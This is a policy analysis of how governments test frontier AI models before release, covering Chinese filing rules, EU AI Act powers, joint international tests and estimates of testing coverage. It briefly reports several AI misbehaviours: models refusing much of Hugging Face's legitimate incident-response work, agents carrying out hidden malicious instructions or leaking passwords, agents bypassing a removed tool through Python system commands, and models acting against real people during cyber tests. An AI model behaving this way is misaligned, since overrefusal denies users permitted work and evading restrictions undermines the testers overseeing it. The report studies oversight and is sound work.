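Foreign models matter to American and British testers because American and British organisations use them. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff tried to respond using Anthropic's models. These refused much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from Z.ai. Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, told Nolan that customers in regulated industries worry about losing access to closed models, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June. The American export order may therefore have pushed some buyers towards models that American officials have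 less chance of testing early.

### How a Chinese AI service gets approved

China regulates generative AI mainly as a service to the public. Its Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to people in mainland China and exempt companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

A company first works out whether its service has "public opinion attributes" or could mobilise people, which in practice includes almost any general chatbot. If so, a company that built, fine-tuned or deployed the model itself must complete a full filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, according to AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*. An app that just calls a model someone else has already filed needs only a simpler registration with the local or provincial cyberspace office.

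For a full filing, the company carries out a security assessment or hires an outside assessor to do it. A technical standard issued in 2024 set out the method. The company had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and people checked the model's answers to a random sample of at least 1,000. At least 90% of those answers had to be acceptable. In separate tests, the model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of ordinary ones. A national standard with broadly the same design replaced this one in November 2025.

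The company then submits its assessment through the local cyberspace office. Officials review the documents and can question the model themselves before the national regulator approves the filing. An approved service gets a number that it must display to users. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the regulator may take down a service if the company skips the filing, particularly if the service has many users or produces illegal content.

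By 30 June 2026 the regulator had recorded 988 filed services and 598 registered applications. In January and February alone, 48 new services completed filing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. CAISI had done far fewer evaluations, 40-odd by May, but a tester can check a chatbot's answers much faster than find out whether an agent can break into a network.

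### What the Chinese tests look for

The 2024 standard lists more than 30 risks. Some, such as biased algorithms, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, are familiar elsewhere. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, points out that others concern how a model answers questions about China's political system and history. A model cannot pass by refusing every political question, because the refusal tests include questions about China's institutions and history that it is expected to answer.

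The first group of risks covers content that violates "core socialist values". It includes subversion and separatism, but also terrorism, violence and obscenity, so the procedure is not purely political censorship. A British regulator would also want a chatbot to refuse some requests for such content.

Dangerous capabilities get much less attention. The 2024 standard included a general instruction for companies to watch for models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and for misuse in writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons. But these were not on the list of risks that the question bank had to cover, so a company could pass without measuring how well its model finds software flaws or whether the model can guide someone through laboratory work.

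Other parts of the system also depend on audience size rather than model capability. Chambers reports that AI companion services need another security assessment when they reach thresholds such as one million registered users. A much more capable model with a few thousand users would not trigger that rule. China's amended Cybersecurity Law gives the state a general duty to strengthen AI risk monitoring and assessment, which regulators could later use as a basis for testing dangerous capabilities.

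The Interim Measures, as worded, do not seem to require a filing just for publishing a model's weights, because a file that people download is not a service to the Chinese public. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai also run chatbots in China, which do require a filing. Anyone else in China who uses the downloaded weights to run a public service on their own servers has to file too. A company in Manchester can run the same weights without showing the Chinese regulator anything.

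### Voluntary tests of dangerous capabilities in China

Some Chinese testing covers the dangers that concern CAISI and AISI, but it happens outside the filing system. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to test their models for weaknesses, which is similar to what the Seoul signatories promised.

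In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published tests of Chinese and Western models for hacking, biological and chemical misuse, manipulation, deception and self-replication. These tests are much closer to AISI's work than the CAC's question bank is. But the laboratory tested models that were already released, and it does not decide whether a company may launch one. Although the tests are good evidence that Chinese researchers can evaluate these dangers, they don't establish that anyone in the Chinese state did so for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 before users had them.

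### What the EU requires of the largest models

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on developers that put a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Californian and New York laws. The people who drafted the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models, according to a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

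The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it. The notice can therefore arrive during training. The developer may argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size, and the Commission can reject the argument. *Article 52* also lets the Commission designate a smaller or unreported model, and requires it to publish a list of the models in the class.

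The developer must then evaluate the model, try to break its safeguards, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control, a broader list than the June order's threshold or CAISI's stated priorities.

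These duties also apply to developers who publish their models' weights. The Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, unless they pose systemic risk. This is the clearest difference from the White House's August framework, which reportedly leaves out open-weight models altogether.

Most of the relevant developers have signed the code of practice, which explains how to comply. The code centres on assessments before a model goes on the market, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. They report the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time of release or, in some cases, up to 15 working days later. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and a company that doesn't sign has to persuade the Commission that it complies in some other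 way.

So the AI Office may know that a model is coming and may receive a detailed report on it. But that report is the developer's account of its own tests, and reading it is not a government test in the sense used here.

### When the AI Office can test a model itself

The AI Office has had the power to run its own evaluations since 2 August 2026, under Article 92 of the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* sets out two grounds for using it. The office may check whether a developer is complying when the information it has requested is not enough, or it may investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts and had only recently held its first meeting when the power took effect.

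The office can appoint outside experts to run the tests. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that draft procedural rules would let the office request source code, the model's weights and access to the computers that host it. Testers could learn considerably more from this access than from sending questions to a public chatbot. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access. Fines for breaching the general-purpose model rules go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

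American officials have no such power under the June order, which lets a developer decline. But the European power probably begins too late to count as pre-deployment testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* reproduces, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer asked for an unreleased model would have a good argument that Article 92 did not yet apply. The office must also consult a board of member states before any evaluation, which makes a quick test before launch even harder.

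The European Commission doesn't plan to routinely use its power to evaluate models under Article 92. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with developers the Commission's "first tool of choice" and says formal powers are for cases where these are not sufficient. The Commission's announcement at the start of enforcement reported no Article 92 evaluation, and it is unclear whether the office has carried one out since. The Commission's access to Mythos came from an agreement it negotiated with Anthropic in the spring, before the power existed.

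Staffing may also limit the office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### Mistral Large 4

Mistral best illustrates the European rules because it is based in the EU, signed the code of practice and publishes its weights. Its Large 4 model, trained on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, is probably big enough for the systemic-risk duties. If each chip managed about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a reasonable working rate, the cluster would pass the Act's compute threshold in about 30 days.

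On 6 October 2026 Mistral opened a public preview of the model on its own servers and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. In the meantime, cybersecurity companies, selected partners and the "state authorities" would attack a version with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities.

Mistral did not name the authorities. They could have included INESIA, France's institute for evaluating AI, or the French cybersecurity agency, and Mistral's wording does not exclude AISI. Mistral also did not say whether the authorities had finished, or even started, before the public preview opened. Large 4 therefore resembles Kimi K3, which a government tested after the first users had access but before the weights were released.

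Mistral also changed the model during the tests, giving it three more weeks of reinforcement learning before publishing it on 29 October. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 had risen from 28% to 41%. Unless the authorities received newer versions during testing, they examined a noticeably weaker model than the one people can now download.

When it released the weights, Mistral reported that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it had measured among open models. That rate holds only until someone retrains the published weights. Stock called Large 4 the best open-weight model for cyber work, but Mistral's own chart shows it scoring 51% on one independent cyber index, behind two other open models. It would be worth having a government check both the safety claim and the capability claim and publish the results.

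The AI Office had a good opportunity to test Large 4 in the 23 days between the preview and the release of the weights. The model was probably on the EU market from the first day of the preview, so Article 92 could apply, and the gap was about three times as long as the week CAISI and AISI spent on Kimi K3. The Commission's formal procedure, which requires discussions and then consultation, seems poorly suited to such a short period. A standing agreement to test during previews would work better, and Mistral had already invited some state authorities in.

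### Joint tests by the international network

Governments could partly make up for gaps in their own access by testing models together. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States belong to a network of testing institutes that was set up in 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its joint exercises have mostly been about testing methods.

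The first exercise, in November 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released four months earlier. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* reports that members ran the same tests on two software platforms and examined how differences in method affected the results. The second exercise tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages.

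The third exercise moved on to agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands of tests. Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages, and Britain led the other on hacking. The report does not list the United States as a participant. It identifies the models only by letter, so readers can't connect the results to any release.

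In the first strand, the testers gave agents plainly malicious tasks, harmless tasks with a hidden malicious instruction, and tasks where a careless agent might leak a password. AISI reports that the agents behaved safely in only about 40% of cases in English. The best result in any language was about 57% for a large closed model and 35% for a smaller open one. Models in an earlier exercise had reached about 99% in conversation. The tasks and models differed, so the results are not directly comparable, but a model that refuses a request in a chat may well carry it out when it has tools.

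In the hacking part of the exercise, two models attempted puzzles from two sets. The better model solved about 68% of the easier set and 11% of the harder set, Cybench. Mistral reports that Large 4 scores 93% on Cybench. The set-ups differed, but the models in the exercise were clearly far less capable than the leading models of late 2026.

The lessons about method are more durable. On the easier set, one model solved 45 of 79 tasks in some attempts and failed them in others, so running each task once would have given a partly random result for more than half of them. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Raising one model's token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million barely helped, even though the model had been running out of tokens on about 81% of its failed Cybench tasks, because it was using them on unproductive approaches. When the testers took away a tool,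 the models often found a way round the restriction, for instance by running system commands from inside a Python script.

Testers can use such findings to learn more from a short period of access. The network had completed its first guide to good practice, mainly for outside evaluators, by the time members met in Seoul in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). None of this gives one member the right to see a model that another member has.

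### Whether a check at home counts

A developer might argue that its model needs no American or British test because its own government has already checked it. How good that argument is depends on what the check examined and when:

| Check | Main dangers | Who runs the tests | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese filing | Prohibited content, discrimination, privacy, infringement | The company or a hired assessor, then officials | Before a public launch in mainland China |
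| EU developer duties | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, loss of control | The company, usually with outside evaluators | Before release in the EU |
| EU Article 92 | The same | The AI Office or experts it appoints | Probably only after release |
| CAISI | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons | CAISI | Before or after release, if it has access |
| AISI | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, safeguards, alignment | AISI | Before or after release, if it has access |

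The argument is weak for a Chinese model. The filing is well timed, since officials can hold up a launch, but the tests mostly cover different dangers. DeepSeek offered its chatbot to the Chinese public under these rules, and CAISI still found the company's R1-0528 model easy to jailbreak. The Chinese regulator's public lists name approved services but don't include their test results, so a foreign government can't pick out the useful parts of an assessment.

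A model that has been through the checks required by the EU AI Act would still not add to coverage, because the developer does the pre-release checks itself and the state's own test, if there is one, probably comes afterwards. The Act does cover more kinds of danger than either American track, and its duties are compulsory, including for open weights and foreign companies. If every developer complied carefully, users might be safer than under a voluntary scheme that tests a few models and leaves out the rest.

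South Korea takes a similar approach. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the very largest models to assess and reduce their models' risks themselves.

A test by a developer's home government could reasonably replace an American or British one if it measured the same dangers, used the version that users would get, and finished before release, and if the American or British government could see the results. Mistral's October tests might meet the first condition, and an agreement between the network's members to share results could meet the last. Such an agreement would not help with DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai, because China does not belong to the network.

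## How much frontier capability passes through government testers

Between January and July 2026, government testers probably examined about half of the most capable new models before the public could use them. For a wider group that includes the best Chinese models, the share was probably closer to a quarter. Both estimates are based on a handful of confirmed tests and could be far off.

### The testers' own totals

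CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, according to NIST. AISI's latest official total is "more than 30 of the most advanced models", from the annual report of the British science and technology department, which runs the institute (DSIT, 2026).

Neither number is a proportion. CAISI counts evaluations, so a model tested both before and after launch may appear twice. Its total also combines pre-release and post-release tests, and includes models that no outside user had received.

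AISI's count includes some models that had already been released when it tested them. The trade association techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes the 30-odd models as mainly general-purpose language models, with open-source ones "where relevant". AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes its work on them as research "using a range of methods", so AISI may have examined some much less thoroughly than others. AISI gave this total in December 2025, and the annual report repeated it the following July.

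Adding the two totals together would count some models twice, since both institutes examined o1 and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The totals also don't show what share of models governments tested. Epoch AI has scored 53 models released between January and July 2026. Many of those were small or cheap versions that a government would have little reason to test, so calculating a useful share requires a rule for which models to count.

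### A formula for coverage

Coverage is the combined weight of the frontier models that a government tester examined before release, divided by the combined weight of all frontier models:

C = Σ(wᵢ × tᵢ) / Σwᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of model i, and tᵢ is 1 if a government tester examined it before release and 0 if not. If one model has a weight of 3 and another a weight of 1, and testers examined only the first, coverage is 75%.

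The right way to weight models depends on the concern. Counting every model equally shows how regularly testers see new releases. Weighting by capability emphasizes the models that could do the most damage in skilled hands. Weighting by use suits everyday faults, such as an agent that is easy to hijack, because these matter more when more people are exposed to them.

A model counts as frontier here if, on its release day, it scored within ten points of the best released model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*). Ten points is a fairly generous margin. Epoch AI put the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models since January at 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A much tighter margin would make coverage look better only by excluding most open-weight models, which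 are the hardest to test early.

### Ten releases from 2026

These ten releases have index scores and at least some public evidence about government testing:

| Release | Date | Index score | Points behind the best | Government test before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb | 155.0 | 1.2 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr | 158.7 | 3.0 | Unclear |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 Apr | 149.2 | 12.5 | Only afterwards |
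| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun | 162.5 | 0 | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 Jun | 152.0 | 10.5 | Only afterwards |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 Jul | 161.1 | 1.4 | Unclear |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 Jul | 154.3 | 8.2 | Unclear |
| Kimi K3 | 16 Jul | 157.3 | 5.2 | Only afterwards |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 Sep | 164 | 0 | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep | 166 | 0 | Yes |

The "unclear" cases differ. Meta's launch documents for Muse Spark 1.1 do not seem to mention government testing. AISI evaluated GPT-5.5, but perhaps only after its launch. US officials saw at least a preview of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, but an American agency probably did.

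The two September scores come from a later edition of the index, which Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162 in that edition, so the change of edition changes its score by about one point.

DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 fall outside the ten-point rule, which leaves eight models. Governments tested three of them before release, and the evidence is unclear for four. Coverage is therefore between 3/8 (38%), if none of the unclear cases was tested, and 7/8 (88%), if all four were.

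The upper bound counts Muse Spark 1.1 as tested, although Meta had no known agreement with either tester. Counting the model as untested lowers the bound to 75%.

The frontier rule makes a large difference:

| Models that count as frontier | Number | Unclear cases untested | Unclear cases tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 points of the best | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Within 10 points | 8 | 38% | 88% |
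| Within 15 points | 10 | 30% | 70% |

A defender of the voluntary system could cite the top row and a critic the bottom row, even if they agreed about every test.

### Weighting by capability

Using the index scores directly as weights barely changes the result. The eight scores add up to about 1,279, and the three tested models account for about 484 of that, or 38% again. All the models score between 154 and 166, so they get nearly equal weights.

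The trouble is that the index has no natural zero. A model with a score of 160 isn't twice as capable as one with a score of 80. It makes more sense to count the points above some older model, such as GPT-5, which scores 150:

- Opus 4.6, Fable 5 and Astra get weights of 5.0, 12.5 and 16, a total of 33.5.
- GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5.1 get 8.7, 11.1, 4.3 and 14, a total of 38.1.
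- Kimi K3 gets 7.3.

The weights total 78.9, so coverage is between 42% (33.5/78.9) and 91% (71.6/78.9). Both bounds rise slightly because two of the three tested models were the best in the world when they were released. The baseline is a choice, and a higher one would give more relative weight to the leading models.

The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range that includes Epoch's central estimates for GPT-5.5 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. An earlier edition of the index put Fable 5 at 161.0, just behind GPT-5.5 Pro. Meta's original Muse Spark was 3.3 points behind the best model in that edition and 6.0 points behind in the later one, so a rule that counts models within five points of the best as frontier would include it only in the earlier edition.

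A single score also doesn't show what a model is good at. Lee found that Astra led on mathematics, with 170, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, with 167 to Astra's 164. Even a high overall score doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

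Where the frontier lies depends on the index used. Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index in October, giving equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Most of the new index uses private questions or answers, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test. The best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points in the old version to 12 in the new one. Open-weight models that looked close to the frontier in September could therefore look far from it in November without having changed.

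Neither index is designed to measure danger. Muse Spark 1.1 roughly matched GPT-5.5 on virology questions, though it was more than four points behind on Epoch's scale. A government worried about biological weapons would want to weight models by their biology capabilities, which would give Muse Spark 1.1 about as much weight as GPT-5.5. No public index scores most new releases on biological or chemical misuse.

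### Weighting by use

No public figures compare how much people use each model across companies' apps, paid services and downloaded copies. OpenRouter, which passes software developers' requests to many companies' models, publishes counts of the text it handles, but those leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. Download counts for open-weight models don't show whether a copy is unused or serves a million customers. A company's revenue figures combine old and new models and reflect little of the use by free users.

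So a use-weighted estimate can only be an illustration. If the three tested models, Opus 4.6, Fable 5 and Astra, together handled 20% of requests to the eight models and Kimi K3 handled 5%, coverage would be 20% if the unclear cases count as untested and 95% if they count as tested. If the three tested models handled 55% of requests instead, the range would be 55% to 95%.

The lower of those shares seems at least as plausible, because people often use models cheaper than the flagship. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant 12 days after GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 143.6, about 18 points behind the best model at the time, so it doesn't count as frontier even if it handled far more conversations than GPT-5.5.

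Cheap updates also catch up with tested flagships. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its September launch. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that in November, within eleven weeks of that launch, GPT-6.2 Sol was level with Astra in general ability at about 15% of the cost per task. A usage-based measure of how much frontier capability is tested would soon depend mostly on whether anyone had tested Sol.

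### A longer list of releases

The ten releases above are unusually well documented, often because a government had intervened or published a report. Applying the same rule to every model that Epoch scored between January and July gives a less selective list of 34 frontier releases. Sixteen came from Anthropic and OpenAI, ten from Chinese developers, and eight from Google, xAI and Meta.

The evidence discussed here confirms a government test before release for only two of the 34, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, which gives a lower bound of 6%. The true share is surely higher, and a close reading of every system card would probably confirm more tests.

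If every company with an American agreement had each model it released after signing tested, testing would have covered 19 of the 34 releases, or 56%. The 19 are all 16 releases from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agreements NIST announced in August 2024, and three models that Google and xAI released after signing in May 2026. This upper estimate leaves out any British tests of models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose developers had not yet signed in the United States, but a few of those would not raise it much.

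The earlier sample of release documents gives a rough estimate between these bounds. Leaving out Opus 4.6, which is already counted, documents named a government test for four of the other eight Anthropic and OpenAI updates. If half of the two companies' 14 unconfirmed releases also went through a government test, and no other company's did, coverage would be (2 + 7)/34, or 26%.

| Models that count as frontier | Releases, Jan to Jul 2026 | Confirmed tests only | Estimate | Every signatory's model tested |
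|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a new record on the index | 4 | 25% | 63% | 100% |
| Within 5 points of the best | 15 | 13% | 50% | 87% |
| Within 10 points | 34 | 6% | 26% | 56% |

Coverage falls as the definition of frontier widens because Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the top of the index, while most developers without agreements are a little below it. Testing by agreement works reasonably well for finding out what the best model can do, but much worse for models five to ten points behind, which include the leading open-weight models.

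The middle estimates are uncertain because they rely on a sample of four out of eight, which has a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 84%. That interval alone means coverage could be anywhere from 25% to 75% under the five-point rule, and from 12% to 41% under the ten-point rule. The sample was also not random, and most of it dates from 2025. Any confidential tests would make the true figures higher.

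Counting versions released together as one release leaves the estimate at 50%. Treating GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro this way, and doing the same for GPT-5.5 and the two strongest GPT-5.6 models, cuts the list from 15 to 12.

By mid-November, four newer models led Artificial Analysis' index: Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic reportedly withheld Opus 5.5 from AISI before launch. Estimates for January to July 2026 may not hold for these models, because testers' access and the amount they publish both changed after July.

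### Brief and narrow tests

The formula counts a tested model in full even if the tester had access for only three days or examined only one risk. For the three tested models in the set of ten, the public record covers only biological risks for Opus 4.6, safeguards for Fable 5 and alignment for Astra.

The formula can allow for this by replacing tᵢ with the fraction of the main dangers that the tester examined. If there are four areas (hacking, chemical and biological weapons, safeguards, and alignment), each of the three tested models scores 0.25 because it has a documented test in one area. With the eight frontier models counted equally, coverage falls from 38% to 0.75/8, or about 9%.

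That is a minimum, because the public record is incomplete and the American tests in particular may have covered more. But none of the eight models would qualify if a test counted only when the public record showed that it measured both hacking and biological capability.

Anthropic and OpenAI do well on a simple tally of outside tests, because governments tested every new generation of their models in the earlier sample. The Future of Life Institute's independent AI Safety Index was more critical of outside testing, finding almost no reviews that were truly independent.

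The two results are compatible because the index assesses a whole company on how free its evaluators are, while the tally records whether a state body examined a particular model. The results agree more closely on xAI and Meta. The institute criticised both companies' safety frameworks, and neither company's documents in the earlier sample named a government test.

Grading a company as a whole would be a poor substitute for checking each of its releases. OpenAI gave Astra to AISI, but 19 days later it launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna, whose documents mention no government tester.

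### Whether the testers could examine every release

The ten-point rule counts 34 releases in seven months as frontier models, or about five a month. CAISI completed 40-odd evaluations up to May, roughly two a month after its first agreements. AISI tested 30-odd models in the two years to December 2025, a little more than one a month. Even if the two institutes had never tested the same model and had done all their testing before release, their past pace would not have covered every frontier model. It would have been about enough to cover the 15 models within five points of the best, which were released at a rate of about two a month.

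Government testers could work faster with more staff. Suppose a decent test takes eight specialists three working weeks, or 120 person-days. Testing 58 models a year, the annual rate implied by the ten-point rule, would then take about 7,000 person-days, or 32 full-time specialists working 220 days each. These staffing assumptions are guesses, so the result is only a rough indication of scale.

AISI could probably manage that. It says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, although its staff also research alignment, safeguards and the control of AI systems. DSIT has set aside £240 million for the institute, apparently over four years, so its annual budget will probably stay roughly level or shrink slightly while models become harder to test.

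The American centre almost certainly could not. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year, 32 of them would take $8 million of its $10 million budget before it paid for any computing. Its duties are also broader. According to NIST, besides testing American models, it has to assess foreign systems, look for hidden backdoors in them, and help write guidelines and standards. In late 2026 it was consulting on a draft guide to measuring how much AI improves people's performance, and NIST says it has also agreed to support evaluations for federal purchasing.

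The centre has had little stable leadership. ABC News reported that its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that the successor resigned in July after three months, leaving NIST's director, Arvind Raman, in temporary charge. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to a report by The Information relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A small office that loses three senior people may struggle to keep up even its earlier pace. The NSA has far greater resources, but the size of its AI testing team is not public.

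Annual averages also understate the problem, because developers don't space out their launches. On 8 and 9 July, xAI released Grok 4.5, OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6, and Meta released Muse Spark 1.1. Assigning eight specialists to each of these five frontier models would take 40 people at the same time, and some of them would have nothing to test a month later. Testers could sensibly use fewer people by testing the strongest GPT-5.6 model fully and the other two briefly.

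Long tests don't suit the pace of releases either. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch's index has changed 17 times since February 2024 and a typical leader stays first for about seven weeks. A 30-day test that began on launch day would take up more than half of that time.

Safety problems can also interrupt government testing. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after disclosing in August that models had acted against real people during its cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that several teams worked on tighter internet controls and live monitoring, and that most testing could resume around 1 October. Fable 5.1 and Astra both launched during the pause. A longer interruption would have left a serious gap, since few other public bodies can run such tests.

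Access to models probably limits AISI more than staffing does. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that Washington's request to withhold new models lasted 17 days before access was restored. They want AISI to do more to build up Britain's private testing industry and to research how to verify what AI systems are doing. That would make the institute less dependent on the goodwill of a few companies. They expect that less pre-release testing would free up staff for this work, though they warn AISI not to overstretch those staff by taking on too much. It would also leave fewer people to test models when companies do share them.
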